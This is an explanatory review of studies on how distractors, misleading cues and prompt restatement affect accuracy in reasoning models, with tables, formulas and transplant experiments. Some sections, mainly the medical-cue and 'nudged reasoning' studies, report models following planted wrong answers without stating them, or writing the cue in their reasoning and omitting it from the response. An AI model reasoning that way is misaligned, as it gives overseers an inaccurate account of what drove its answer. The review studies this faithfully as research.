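When extra reasoning lowers accuracy, distractors may not be the cause. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made three small models keep reasoning on ordinary mathematics problems. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced it with the word "Wait". In one series on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% as the average reached 15,980 tokens.

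They explain the rise and fall with a simple model. Imagine that answers are points on a line. The model's answers have an average of $\mu_\pi$ and a variance of $\sigma_\pi^2$. The reward for an answer is highest at the correct point, $\mu_r$, and decreases on both sides in a bell curve with a variance of $\sigma_r^2$. Let $d$ be the distance between $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_r$, and let $v$ be the sum of the two variances. The expected reward is then

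$$\frac{e^{-d^2/(2v)}}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}$$

Suppose longer reasoning only makes the answers more varied, so that $\sigma_\pi^2$ grows, and $v$ with it. If the model's average answer is far from the correct one, more variety helps at first, because some answers now land near the target. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the reward peaks when

$$v = d^2$$

Beyond that point, more variety makes things worse. If the average answer is already close to the correct one, extra variety does harm from the start. In the fruit question, for example, a model that answers at once is nearly always right, so extra variety can only move its answers away from 2.

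Ghosal and colleagues checked part of their explanation by sampling several answers after each "Wait" from the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The answers became more varied, which fits the explanation, but this would also happen if the model's reasoning were deteriorating for some other reason.

The same effect might account for some of Opus 4's fall on Misleading Math. The counting questions always come with one to five distractors, so there is no curve showing how accuracy changes with longer reasoning when the question is only about two fruits. Two findings suggest that the distractors do matter for the Claude models. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got worse only when there were several distractors, and Sonnet 4's accuracy stayed steady on ordinary arithmetic. But more distractors also led to longer traces, and the arithmetic traces were short, so neither comparison completely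 separates distraction from length.

Reasoning can still improve accuracy. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5 answered 20.1% of questions correctly at its minimal setting and 41.4% with thinking. On FRAMES, another question set, its accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. "Not effective" in the title refers to letting a model that already thinks do so for longer.

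### Distractors that resemble the question

*Lost in the Noise* found that models' NoisyBench scores fell sharply when prompts contained distractors. It also sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by how similar they were in meaning. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the number of reasoning tokens rose.

Output length had a weak negative correlation with distractor length, so longer prompts alone don't explain the extra reasoning. The model appears to use the extra tokens to check whether a similar distractor is useful, and it can dismiss an unrelated one quickly.

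*Lost in the Noise* takes this as a sign that more reasoning often lowers accuracy when distractors are present. But as before, the two could have a common cause. A distractor's similarity to the question could make the trace longer and, separately, make the answer worse. To test whether the extra tokens do harm, an experimenter would have to vary the amount of reasoning while keeping the distractor the same. The five groups probably also differ in more than similarity, since the hard negatives are designed to imitate the question and the random documents and chats aren't.

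A second analysis does keep the distractors the same. It repeats the natural design, with five answers per question ranked by length. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on Musique (questions that combine facts from several documents) and TauBench Retail (customer service tasks), and less accurate on BBQ (social bias) and BBEH-Mini (logical reasoning). With hard negatives as distractors, longer answers were less accurate on all four.

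The reversal on Musique and TauBench Retail is more interesting than a fall alone, because the same ranking had shown a benefit on clean prompts. But confusion can also explain it. If hard negatives confuse the model in more of its runs, and confused runs are long, the ranking will show a loss instead of a benefit even if length itself is harmless. A controlled version of this test would settle whether length does harm, but *Lost in the Noise* didn't include one, so the controlled evidence in these two studies comes from models released in 2025.

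Two other measurements suggest that the confusion comes from the distractors. As the number of hard negatives rose from zero to ten, the models' uncertainty about their output tokens increased steadily. Qwen3-4B-Thinking also gave much more attention to the distractor in Misleading Math questions it got wrong than in those it got right.

### Shakespeare in front of a math problem

If distractors did their damage mainly by making models think for too long, irrelevant text that shortened the reasoning should be harmless or even helpful. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found that it isn't. They put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems and labeled the plays as old data. All five models wrote less and got fewer problems right:

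| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy with Shakespeare | Tokens, problem alone | Tokens with Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

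The study's largest reduction in trace length, 74%, occurred when Gemini 3 Flash answered graduate-level science questions in a chat that had begun with an unrelated problem. Its accuracy barely changed, from 89.6% to 88.7%, so a much shorter trace isn't always worse. On the olympiad problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones, at least for the two models whose results Rodionov and colleagues broke down by difficulty.

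Most of the shortening was at the end of the trace. On a set of easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B wrote its first candidate answer after 698 tokens with Shakespeare and 797 without, a 12% reduction. The part after that answer, where a model usually checks its work, shrank by 36%.

Rodionov and colleagues then tested whether the prompt itself was making the model stop early. They cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model generate 64 new ones under different prompts. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 46% of cases. Without Shakespeare, it did so in 21% of cases and wrote "wait" about twice as often. The traces were identical up to the cut, so the difference must come from the prompt.

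This matters for self-priming because the models hardly mentioned the distractor. The experimenters found only brief remarks in Qwen3-32B's traces, such as a question about whether the problem came from *Coriolanus*, after which the trace returned to the mathematics. Distractors can evidently lower accuracy even when the trace repeats them little and is no longer than usual.

Rodionov and colleagues chose Shakespeare as a distractor because it is unusually easy to dismiss. They didn't want models to spend time looking for a use for the text, as models do in Misleading Math. When the researchers replaced the plays with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-27B again wrote about half as much as they did for the problem alone, and their accuracy was within half a point of the Shakespeare results. However, the lemmas shared only the general subject of mathematics with the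 problem and weren't tailored to it in the way that a 61% probability fits a question beginning with "calculate".

Finally, they appended "Wait, let's check everything again" to the traces that models had written with Shakespeare plays in the prompt. With the plays still there, Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% and Qwen3.5's from 67.8% to 68.5%. When they removed the plays before the check, accuracy was 71.8% for Gemma 4 and 69.3% for Qwen3.5. More reasoning therefore helped slightly even with the distractor present, whereas it hurt the Claude models on Misleading Math.

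The difficulty of the problems may explain this contrast. These models get about a quarter of the olympiad problems wrong on a clean prompt, so further checking can correct mistakes, whereas their first answer to the fruit question is usually right. The type of distractor may also explain it, because a passage from *Coriolanus* gives the model nothing to use in a calculation. Adding Misleading Math's probability riddles to olympiad problems and varying the reasoning budget would help distinguish these explanations.

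## When repeating the prompt goes with errors and when it helps

In the Shakespeare experiment, accuracy fell even though the traces hardly mentioned the distractor. The second premise is about the more common case, in which a model copies the distractor and then gets the answer wrong. Testing this premise requires distinguishing between mention, rejection and reliance, which a simple word search can't do. In the fruit question, a model *mentions* the 61% if the number appears anywhere in its output. It *rejects* the number if it writes that the variety has no bearing on the count. It *relies* on the number if its answer would be different without it. An explicit rejection is always a mention, but reliance can occur with or without a mention.

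### Mention without influence, and influence without mention

In the DRIFTLENS study, Fang and colleagues told human annotators to distinguish between repeating an irrelevant fact and being influenced by it. The annotators saw an irrelevant fact about the user, a question, and a response divided into numbered steps. They had to pick the first step that would be different without the fact, and merely "acknowledging, mentioning, or repeating" the fact didn't count as influence. In one worked example, a conventionally attractive user asks why people of any appearance should be allowed to buy the same beauty products. The first two steps are about equal access and self-expression. The third argues that the user, being attractive, may better understand the social benefits of appearance, so the correct label is step 3.

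This is still a judgment about an imagined response, whereas the study's automatic measure compares real ones. A language model assigns each step to one of 11 categories of values, such as "cultural respect and tradition". The measure then finds the best alignment between the steps written with and without the user fact, and divides the number of mismatches by the length of the longer sequence. Scores range from 0, when all the categories match, to 1, when none do. In all four models, all ten kinds of user fact produced more drift than meaningless prefixes did.

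One published example shows that a response can drift substantially without mentioning a fact added to the prompt. A user asks whether it was wrong to ask a new neighbor if her African children were adopted. Without any facts about the user, the response has three steps about cultural respect and concludes that the question may have been inappropriate. When the prompt adds that the user is conventionally attractive, the response never mentions it, but all three steps now fall under emotional connection, which gives a drift score of 1. The conclusion also changes to "not necessarily wrong".

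After training to reduce drift, the model does mention the user's looks. It suggests that an attractive user "may have felt a need to assess the neighbor's family dynamics", a strange use of an irrelevant fact. Yet its steps again fall under cultural respect, so the drift score is 0. These are single responses, and random sampling could explain the first change. The questions also have no correct answers, so the study measures changes in reasoning rather than errors.

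### Wrong answers mention the distractor more often

Testing whether mentioning a distractor is linked to errors requires questions with known answers. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Distract-Bench, a benchmark of 506 questions, many of them mathematical, about pictures. The researchers added a true but irrelevant annotation to each picture, leaving the correct answer unchanged. Human annotators made the first 100 examples, AI models generated the rest, and people checked every picture.

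In one example used to guide the AI models, the task is to find the number behind the butterfly in the equation 2005 − 205 = 1300 + butterfly. The answer is 500. The added annotation is a circle around 205 with "= 200 + 5" written underneath. The note is correct but useless, and could lead a model to answer 205.

Sun and colleagues recorded whether each output explicitly referred to the annotation and whether its answer was right. They tested ten models, including several reasoning models together with the ordinary models they were built from:

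| Model | Type | Fall in accuracy (points) | Mention, all answers | Mention, right answers | Mention, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Base | 6.3 | 19.0% | 13.7% | 33.8% |
| R1-OneVision | Reasoning | 10.7 | 25.1% | 16.1% | 39.3% |
| MM-Eureka | Reasoning | 9.7 | 21.9% | 16.8% | 35.2% |
| MMR1 | Reasoning | 8.1 | 31.4% | 27.3% | 44.0% |
| Vision-R1 | Reasoning | 11.1 | 19.0% | 12.0% | 32.6% |
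| OpenVLThinker | Reasoning | 12.8 | 26.5% | 21.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Base | 1.2 | 37.5% | 35.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Reasoning | 4.0 | 38.9% | 32.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 7.5 | 22.5% | 13.5% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 3.6 | 18.4% | 9.1% | 53.4% |

All ten models mentioned the distractor more often in wrong answers than in right ones, so the second premise holds here. GPT-5 has the widest gap, but its figures presumably come from its visible responses because OpenAI doesn't release the model's raw reasoning.

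The table also shows how often answers that mention the distractor are wrong. For GPT-5, about 61% of them are wrong, compared with 13% of answers that don't mention it. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the figures are 22% and 13%, so a mention is a much weaker sign of error than it is for GPT-5. The count includes mentions that reject the distractor as well as those that use it in a calculation, so some of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's many mentions may be rejections.

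Every reasoning model lost more accuracy than its base model, and most also mentioned the distractor more often. When Sun and colleagues blurred or otherwise degraded the original pictures, the reasoning models kept about as much of their accuracy as the base models did, so the larger loss wasn't because they were worse at reading difficult pictures.

However, how often a model mentions distractors doesn't explain how much accuracy it loses. Vision-R1 mentioned the distractor exactly as often as its base model but lost nearly twice as much accuracy. MMR1 had the highest mention rate of the five reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the smallest loss. Across all ten models, the correlation between mention rate and lost accuracy is about −0.44, so models that mentioned distractors more tended to lose less. Ten related models are too few to support a firm conclusion, but this result doesn't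 support the idea that mentioning distractors makes a model fragile.

### Three explanations for the same correlation

Self-priming could produce this correlation, but so could confusion, as with long traces. A confused model may search the picture for anything usable and also get the answer wrong. A model could also rely on the distractor before repeating it. If it uses the distractor for some other reason, such as its position in the picture, it can hardly write out the calculation without naming the distractor's numbers.

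These explanations predict different results if an experimenter stops the model from mentioning the distractor. If self-priming causes the errors, accuracy should rise. If confusion causes them, the model should stay confused and still get the problem wrong. If the model relies on the distractor before mentioning it, it may use the distractor silently, unless it needs to write the numbers down to calculate with them.

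Distract-Bench doesn't include such an experiment, but its figures suggest that confusion plays a large part. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer that mentioned the distractor on 11.3% of the questions, yet the distractors lowered its accuracy by only 3.6 points. Unless they also turned some wrong answers right, GPT-5 would have got at least two thirds of those questions wrong anyway. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the corresponding figures are 8.3% and 1.2 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that distractors enter the reasoning and lead to incorrect answers. That is probably true in some cases, but many of the mentions that look harmful may be on problems the model couldn't solve anyway.

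### Models follow a bare assertion more and mention it less

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared two kinds of misleading cue and found that the kind models repeated more misled them less. This suggests that cues don't work mainly by getting the model to repeat them.

The study used 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions and added one sentence after the answer options. In one version, the sentence gave fabricated evidence, such as a false claim about which duct drains a part of the liver. In the other, it simply asserted an answer, such as "The correct answer is D." For any given question, both sentences supported the same wrong option and were attributed to the same source. The three models tested were R1-14B (a small model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs), gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.4.

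| Model | Uptake, no cue | Uptake, evidence | Uptake, assertion | Responses mentioning evidence | Responses mentioning assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% | 48% | 13% |

The "no cue" column shows how often each model chose the same wrong option when no sentence was added. The assertion raised uptake by 10.5 points more than the evidence did in R1-14B, 19.7 points more in gpt-oss-120b and 27.2 points more in GPT-5.4. Yet all three models mentioned the assertion much less often than the evidence.

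The mention rates come from a subset of 1,153 questions in which the added sentence had no stated source. GPT-4.1 judged each output sentence by sentence, and a human annotator agreed with it on 97 of 100 sampled outputs. Any paraphrase of the fabricated claim counted as a mention of the evidence, but a sentence counted as a mention of the assertion only if it referred to the suggestion itself ("the prompt says the answer is D"). Concluding that the answer is D didn't count. This rule is sensible, but it gives the assertion fewer ways to be counted.

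More importantly, these rates cover only the visible response. The cue appears in 81–98% of the two open models' reasoning traces. Among runs that ended in the injected answer, it was absent from only 208 of R1-14B's 1,779 traces (12%) and 29 of gpt-oss-120b's 1,401 (2%). These two models usually wrote the cue down while reasoning and then left it out of the response. GPT-5.4's traces aren't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it does the same.

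A cue can affect an answer even when the trace never restates it, though this is the less common case in these two models. For either cue, at most 19% of R1-14B's traces are silent, or about 440 of 2,306. Of these silent traces, 208 gave the injected answer. That is at least 47%, compared with the 12% of the time R1-14B chose that option without a cue. Transplants of some of these traces, which the next section covers, also point to influence.

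### When a mention is a sign of reliance

The published rates and counts also allow a comparison like the one in Distract-Bench. The following figures, which are approximate because the published rates are rounded, show how often a response gave the injected answer, depending on whether it mentioned the cue:

| Model | Evidence, mentioned | Evidence, not mentioned | Assertion, mentioned | Assertion, not mentioned |
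|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 79% | 9% | 70% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 15% | Nearly all | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 2% | 80% | 61% |

When a response doesn't mention a cue that consists of fabricated evidence, the model usually hasn't followed it. The lack of a mention is little evidence of this if the cue is a bare assertion, and R1-14B was more likely to have followed the assertion when its response didn't mention it.

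This difference fits the explanation that relying on a distractor causes a model to mention it. A false claim about the liver can serve as a reason for an answer, so a response that relies on it will normally state it. The assertion "The correct answer is D" isn't a medical reason, so a model can follow it and defend option D with ordinary medical arguments without mentioning the assertion.

The riddle about the two fruits is more like the evidence in this respect, so mentioning distractors of this kind should correlate strongly with error, whether or not self-priming exists.

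### Repeating the question can raise accuracy

Hao and colleagues argue that repetition can help, whereas so far it has looked harmful or neutral. They studied what they call the "echo of prompt", a restatement of the question at the start of a trace. Using a small classifier trained to recognize echoes, they found them in 71–86% of traces on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 63.8% of the problems when it began with an echo and 57.2% when it didn't. But the researchers didn't control when the model echoed, so the two groups of problems may differ in difficulty.

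Their main measure, the Echo Likelihood Gap, puts a number on the comparison mentioned earlier, between a full trace and the same trace without its echo. For a trace $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, the average log-probability per token is

$$\mathcal{L}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gap is the full trace's average minus the trimmed trace's average. A positive gap means the model assigns the full trace a higher probability per token. The average gap was 2.52 for correct traces and 2.44 for wrong ones. The difference is in the direction Hao and colleagues predicted, but it is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the gap is a very weak indicator of whether any particular trace is right.

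To check that longer echoes weren't responsible, they put the gap and the length of the echo into the same regression. Each one-unit increase in the gap multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.27, while length had no significant effect. The gap was also positive at every echo length.

Another problem is that the "echo" they removed may have included some of the actual reasoning along with the restatement. The removed part averaged 219 tokens, but in their later training data, adding an echo lengthened a solution by only about 39 tokens, from 136 to 175. However, a different model wrote those solutions.

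Hao and colleagues also calculated how much more probable the echo makes the rest of the trace. This effect was slightly larger in wrong traces (1.29) than in correct ones (1.14). They suggest it may be a kind of confirmation bias, in which the echo also strengthens flawed reasoning that sounds coherent. If so, an echo commits the model more strongly to the reasoning that follows, which would be a disadvantage when that reasoning is wrong.

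### How an echo might refocus attention

The proposed explanation is that repeating the prompt helps by giving later steps a fresh copy of the problem to attend to. In layers 7–18 of the model's 32, tokens in correct traces gave 14.45% of their attention to the opening of the trace, compared with 11.58% in wrong traces. Attention to the original question differed much less, at 12.17% in correct traces and 11.51% in wrong ones.

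The difference remained when Hao and colleagues replaced the estimated echo with the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of the trace. These checks control for the length of the opening, but not for the length of the rest of the trace. Wrong traces tend to be longer, so attention is spread over more text. But that would probably also reduce attention to the original question, so it may not explain the whole difference.

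Hao and colleagues tested this more directly by intervening on the trace. For problems that a model had got wrong, they took a trace that contained no echo, cut it off halfway, and let the model continue, either directly or after they inserted "now I need to look back at the question again:". With the insertion, accuracy rose from 15.85% to 26.22% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 21.34% to 29.27% for Qwen3-8B. It stayed at 10.56% for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had no reasoning training.

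The two continuations started from the same half-finished trace, so the inserted phrase caused the improvement. But the phrase doesn't itself repeat the question. It may have helped by leading the model to restate the problem, or just by prompting it to check its work. The test had no third condition with a phrase such as "let me check that again", which could have helped distinguish these explanations.

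### Two ways to add an echo

Hao and colleagues turned the idea into two methods. The first, Echoic Prompting, needs no training. After the model has written some reasoning, a program adds a reminder to look back at the question, repeats the question, and lets the model continue. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, this worked better than inserting generic words such as "So" and "Hmm" with the same token budget, so extra length can't explain the advantage.

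The second method, Echo-Distilled SFT, trains a model on solutions that begin with an echo. Hao and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write solutions to GSM8K training problems and kept the correct ones. They made one version of the dataset in which every solution begins with an echo and another with the echoes removed, then trained the same models on each:

| Model | GSM8K, echo | GSM8K, no echo | MathQA, echo | MathQA, no echo |
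|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 94.2% | 90.8% | 58.8% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 90.3% | 53.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 78.2% | 80.5% | 34.8% | 31.4% |

Training with echoes was better in five of the six comparisons. The exception, DeepSeek on GSM8K, becomes a near tie (79.7% against 79.5%) with more lenient answer extraction. Models trained with echoes also scored higher on a third set, Hendrycks-MATH, but all scores there were 10% or lower. That is implausibly low for these models, so the scoring probably missed many correct answers.

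The training comparison doesn't control for length, since the solutions with echoes were longer. When adding echoes, gpt-oss-120b was also instructed to repeat the question or its key parts several times, so the two datasets may differ in more than their openings.

### An opening that restates the task and fails

Restating the task doesn't help if the model then fails to work on it. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first one or two tokens of a base model's response and let the model write the rest. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to be an assistant or a reasoning model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Olmo-3-7B solved 42% with no fixed opening and 78% when its response began with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay".

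When the response began with "Problem", the model solved only 6.3%. In one example, the model restates the task under that heading and lists the steps of a solution, but never calculates the answer. A single example from a base model doesn't show that the restatement caused the low score. The word "Problem" may have led the model to imitate training documents that describe solutions without carrying them out. Wang and colleagues found that the model's internal activations after this opening resembled those for documents about reasoning methods.

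They also showed that the effect of an opening word can come from the text that followed it in training rather than from the word itself. When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of the training data, beginning a response with "Chicken" raised accuracy to 37.2%, about the same as "Okay" (38.3%). With the unedited data, accuracy with "Chicken" was 2.4%.

Some of the benefit of Echo-Distilled SFT may come from the first word or two of each echo rather than from the restated question. The echoes that gpt-oss-120b added began with phrases such as "Okay, let me see" and "Alright, so the question is". Wang and colleagues found that the opening "Alright," alone raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 72% to 87% for Qwen3-14B, a larger relative of the models that Hao and colleagues trained.

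### What the model repeats and what it does next

The experiments on helpful repetition used ordinary mathematics problems with no added distractors. Almost everything in such a problem is needed for the solution, so an echo repeats useful facts. In one correct solution to a problem about selling duck eggs, the later steps attended mostly to the quantities in the echo, such as the 16 eggs. In the fruit question, a full echo would include the 61% as well as the apple and the orange, and the same mechanism could direct attention to the percentage or to the fruit. Whether repetition helps probably depends first on which part of the prompt the model repeats.

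Whether repeating part of the prompt helps also depends on what the model does with that part. One of the DRIFTLENS training methods teaches the model to mention distractors and reject them. The model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, where the better response must be fully helpful, not be distracted by the user fact, and explicitly acknowledge that the fact is irrelevant. After this training, human annotators judged responses free of the fact's influence more often for all three models, by 3 to 12 percentage points.

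The worse responses were also less helpful, so the acknowledgment may not have caused this improvement. But the result shows that a model can become less distracted even when it learns from responses that mention a distractor. A count like the one in Distract-Bench would count these rejections the same way as a trace that multiplies 0.61 by 2.

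## Whether a trace carries a cue's influence by itself

Experimenters test the third premise, that the trace has an influence of its own, by pairing a prompt with a trace that the model wrote for a different prompt. Counting how often a trace mentions the distractor can't test this, because the distractor is also in the prompt and could affect the answer from there. Most of these experiments use misleading cues instead of plain distractors.

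### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians call this method causal mediation analysis. It splits the effect of a cue into a direct part, which goes straight from the prompt to the answer, and an indirect part, which passes through the trace. Let $x$ be a prompt without the cue and $x_h$ the same prompt with it. The model writes the trace $c$ for $x$ and the trace $c_h$ for $x_h$. If $p(x, c)$ is the probability of the cued answer when the model's input is prompt $x$ followed by trace $c$, the total effect of the cue is

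$$\text{TE} = p(x_h, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measure the two parts by changing only the prompt or only the trace, and average over many questions:

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Here is an invented example. In the fruit question, the cue is a friend who insists that there are three fruits. The model answers "three" with these probabilities:

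| | Trace from the prompt without the cue | Trace from the prompt with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the cue | 2% | 42% |
| Prompt with the cue | 12% | 62% |

The total effect is 62 − 2 = 60 percentage points. The direct effect is 12 − 2 = 10 points and the indirect effect is 42 − 2 = 40. These add up to 50 instead of 60 because, in this example, the friend's claim has more effect when the trace already favors three. With the cue in the prompt, swapping the traces makes a difference of 62 − 12 = 50 points, so the trace accounts for between 40 and 50 of the 60 points.

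The indirect effect can also be negative. A cue may lead the model to write a trace containing reasons against the cued answer, and that trace then makes the answer less likely.

Zaman and Srivastava applied the formulas to traces that don't mention the cue. When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for three small instruction-tuned models on three sets of questions. Its size relative to the direct effect depended on the model and the type of cue. A metadata field that gave away the answer affected the models' answers mostly directly, whereas a formatting cue (black squares next to the supposedly correct options) affected them mostly through the trace. In Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the metadata cue had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the traces counteracted the cue.

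Some of these traces probably did mention the cue. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to sort them, and it found only 31% of the mentions that human annotators found.

### Moving the trace one sentence at a time

A complete trace usually ends by stating an answer or making it obvious, so moving the whole trace can produce a large indirect effect even if only the last few sentences matter. *Thought Branches* avoids this problem by moving the beginning of a trace and letting the model write the rest. The experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and multiple-choice exam questions with a professor's hint in favor of a wrong option. It went as follows:

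1. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it.
2. The experimenters kept 40 problems on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points.
3. For each problem, they chose by hand one trace that led to the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.
4. They cut this trace after its first sentence, placed that sentence after the prompt without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times.
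5. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the trace.

The model mostly didn't correct the transplanted reasoning once the hint was gone, as it should have if the hint had made it write obviously bad arguments. The hinted answer became more likely as the transplanted part grew, usually gradually rather than at any particular sentence. *Thought Branches* calls this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step.

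One of these decisions is whether to recheck an earlier step. A recheck often starts with the word "Wait", which appeared 30% less often across all the traces when the prompt contained the hint. Shakespeare's plays had a similar effect in the experiment on olympiad problems, although they didn't suggest any answer.

### A rising curve is normal for a trace that ends in that answer

The experimenters chose only traces that ended in the hinted answer, which affects how to read the curves. Suppose a model answers B in 5% of its runs on a question with no hint. If we cut only the traces that ended in B at various points and let the model continue, the probability of B rises from 5% to nearly 100% by the end, although there was no cue. If we do the same with all of the model's traces, the average stays at 5% at every cut, because continuing a trace under its original prompt only resamples the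 ending.

A rise alone is therefore not evidence of a cue's influence. To show an indirect effect, the hint must also make such traces more common, which *Thought Branches* ensured by keeping only problems where the hint worked. Together, the two findings are good evidence that the trace carries some of the hint's influence. But the curves exaggerate the average indirect effect, which is calculated over all the traces a model writes with the hint, including those in which it ignores the hint.

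The gradual rise may not be specific to cues either. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tracked how Qwen3-1.7B arrived at wrong answers to ordinary math problems. With thinking on, the probability of the eventual wrong answer rose gradually in 59% of wrong responses and suddenly in 24%. This is a much smaller model and a different kind of question, but the result suggests that many wrong answers become more likely gradually even without a hint.

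### Medical traces

Linzmayer and Elhadad repeated the transplants with the medical questions from their study of fabricated evidence and bare assertions. In that study, models followed assertions more often than evidence but mentioned them less. They used the same 14-billion-parameter model and selected 40 traces, 20 for each kind of cue. Each trace gave the cued answer without mentioning the cue, on a question where the cue had raised the rate of that answer by more than 20 percentage points. Because the traces were long (a median of 88 sentences for evidence and 74 for assertions), they cut them after every fourth sentence and ran 30 continuations from each cut, or 28,870 in total.

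| | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Point in the trace where the cued answer reaches a probability of 0.5 (median) | 35% | 72% |
| Average probability of the cued answer over the whole trace (median) | 0.56 | 0.24 |

Evidence seems to affect the reasoning early on, while an assertion has most of its effect near the conclusion. This fits the earlier point that fabricated evidence, unlike a bare assertion, can serve as a reason for an answer.

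Linzmayer and Elhadad warn that they had no matched set of clean traces (those written without a cue). Models may commit to an answer late even without a cue, which could explain some of the late rise under assertions. This is less likely to explain the difference between the two kinds of cue, since the selection rules were the same for both.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, transplanting 40 traces that neither mentioned nor followed the cue into the prompt that contained it. As the transplanted part grew, the probability of the cued answer fell, reaching 0.5 after 29% of the trace when the cue was evidence and 55% when it was an assertion. A trace can therefore also protect a model from a cue that is still in the prompt. The protection was nearly complete against evidence, where the median probability of the cued answer ended at 0.03, but under assertions it ended at 0.28. That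 remainder looks like a direct effect of the cue, because the trace itself had led to a different answer.

Both transplant studies chose traces that never mention the cue, so restating the cue can't explain those traces' influence. In the medical study, few mentions probably slipped through, since the automatic judge flagged every one that the human annotator found. The transplants therefore support the third premise, at least for cues in this one model, but they don't test self-priming. They also leave out most of this model's traces, which do mention the cue.

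### When the prompt already settles the answer

Du and colleagues found what looks like the opposite result when they tested a cue. They measured how much each step of a trace changes the probability of the answer that the model eventually gave. If $s$ is the text before a step $a$, this change is

$$A(s, a) = p(\text{answer} \mid s, a) - p(\text{answer} \mid s)$$

They called this change in probability the step's advantage and estimated it by letting the model continue 50 times from before and after each step. They counted a step as consequential if they were confident it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

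The test used 100 stories about personal conflicts. Most readers thought the author of each story was in the wrong, and the cue suggested the opposite. Qwen3-1.7B agreed with the cued verdict 37% of the time without the cue and 95% of the time with it. The share of its responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. In one published example, the probability of the final answer stays close to 1 from the first step to the last.

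The result from Du and colleagues is consistent with the cue acting directly or through the trace. The cue stayed in the prompt while the model continued, so the model wrote every new trace under the cue's influence. If nearly all of those traces lead to the cued answer, its probability will be close to 1 from the start, whether or not the model needs the trace to get there. Only a transplant can separate these possibilities, and Du and colleagues didn't run one. Their result does show that a strong cue can make the answer predictable before the model has restated anything, which leaves little room for a restatement to increase the cue's effect.

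### A test for the restatement alone

The comparison that defines $\Delta$ tests for self-priming. The riddle stays in the prompt, and the model continues many times from either its own restatement of the riddle or unrelated text of the same length.

No published experiment seems to have done this. Hao and colleagues came close by inserting a reminder to look back at the question, but the reminder referred to the whole question and the problems had no distractors. Other insertion experiments use text that already points to an answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) puts a hint into the trace, and *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) replaces an intermediate result in a lookup task to see whether the final answer changes to match.

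Their controls and those in related studies are still useful. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* compares a real trace with an unrelated trace, a same-length extract of the relevant text, and no trace. For the fruit question, a similar control would be a sentence that repeats the apple and the orange but not the percentage. Without it, an experimenter couldn't tell whether repeating the riddle is harmful or repeating any part of the prompt has the same effect.

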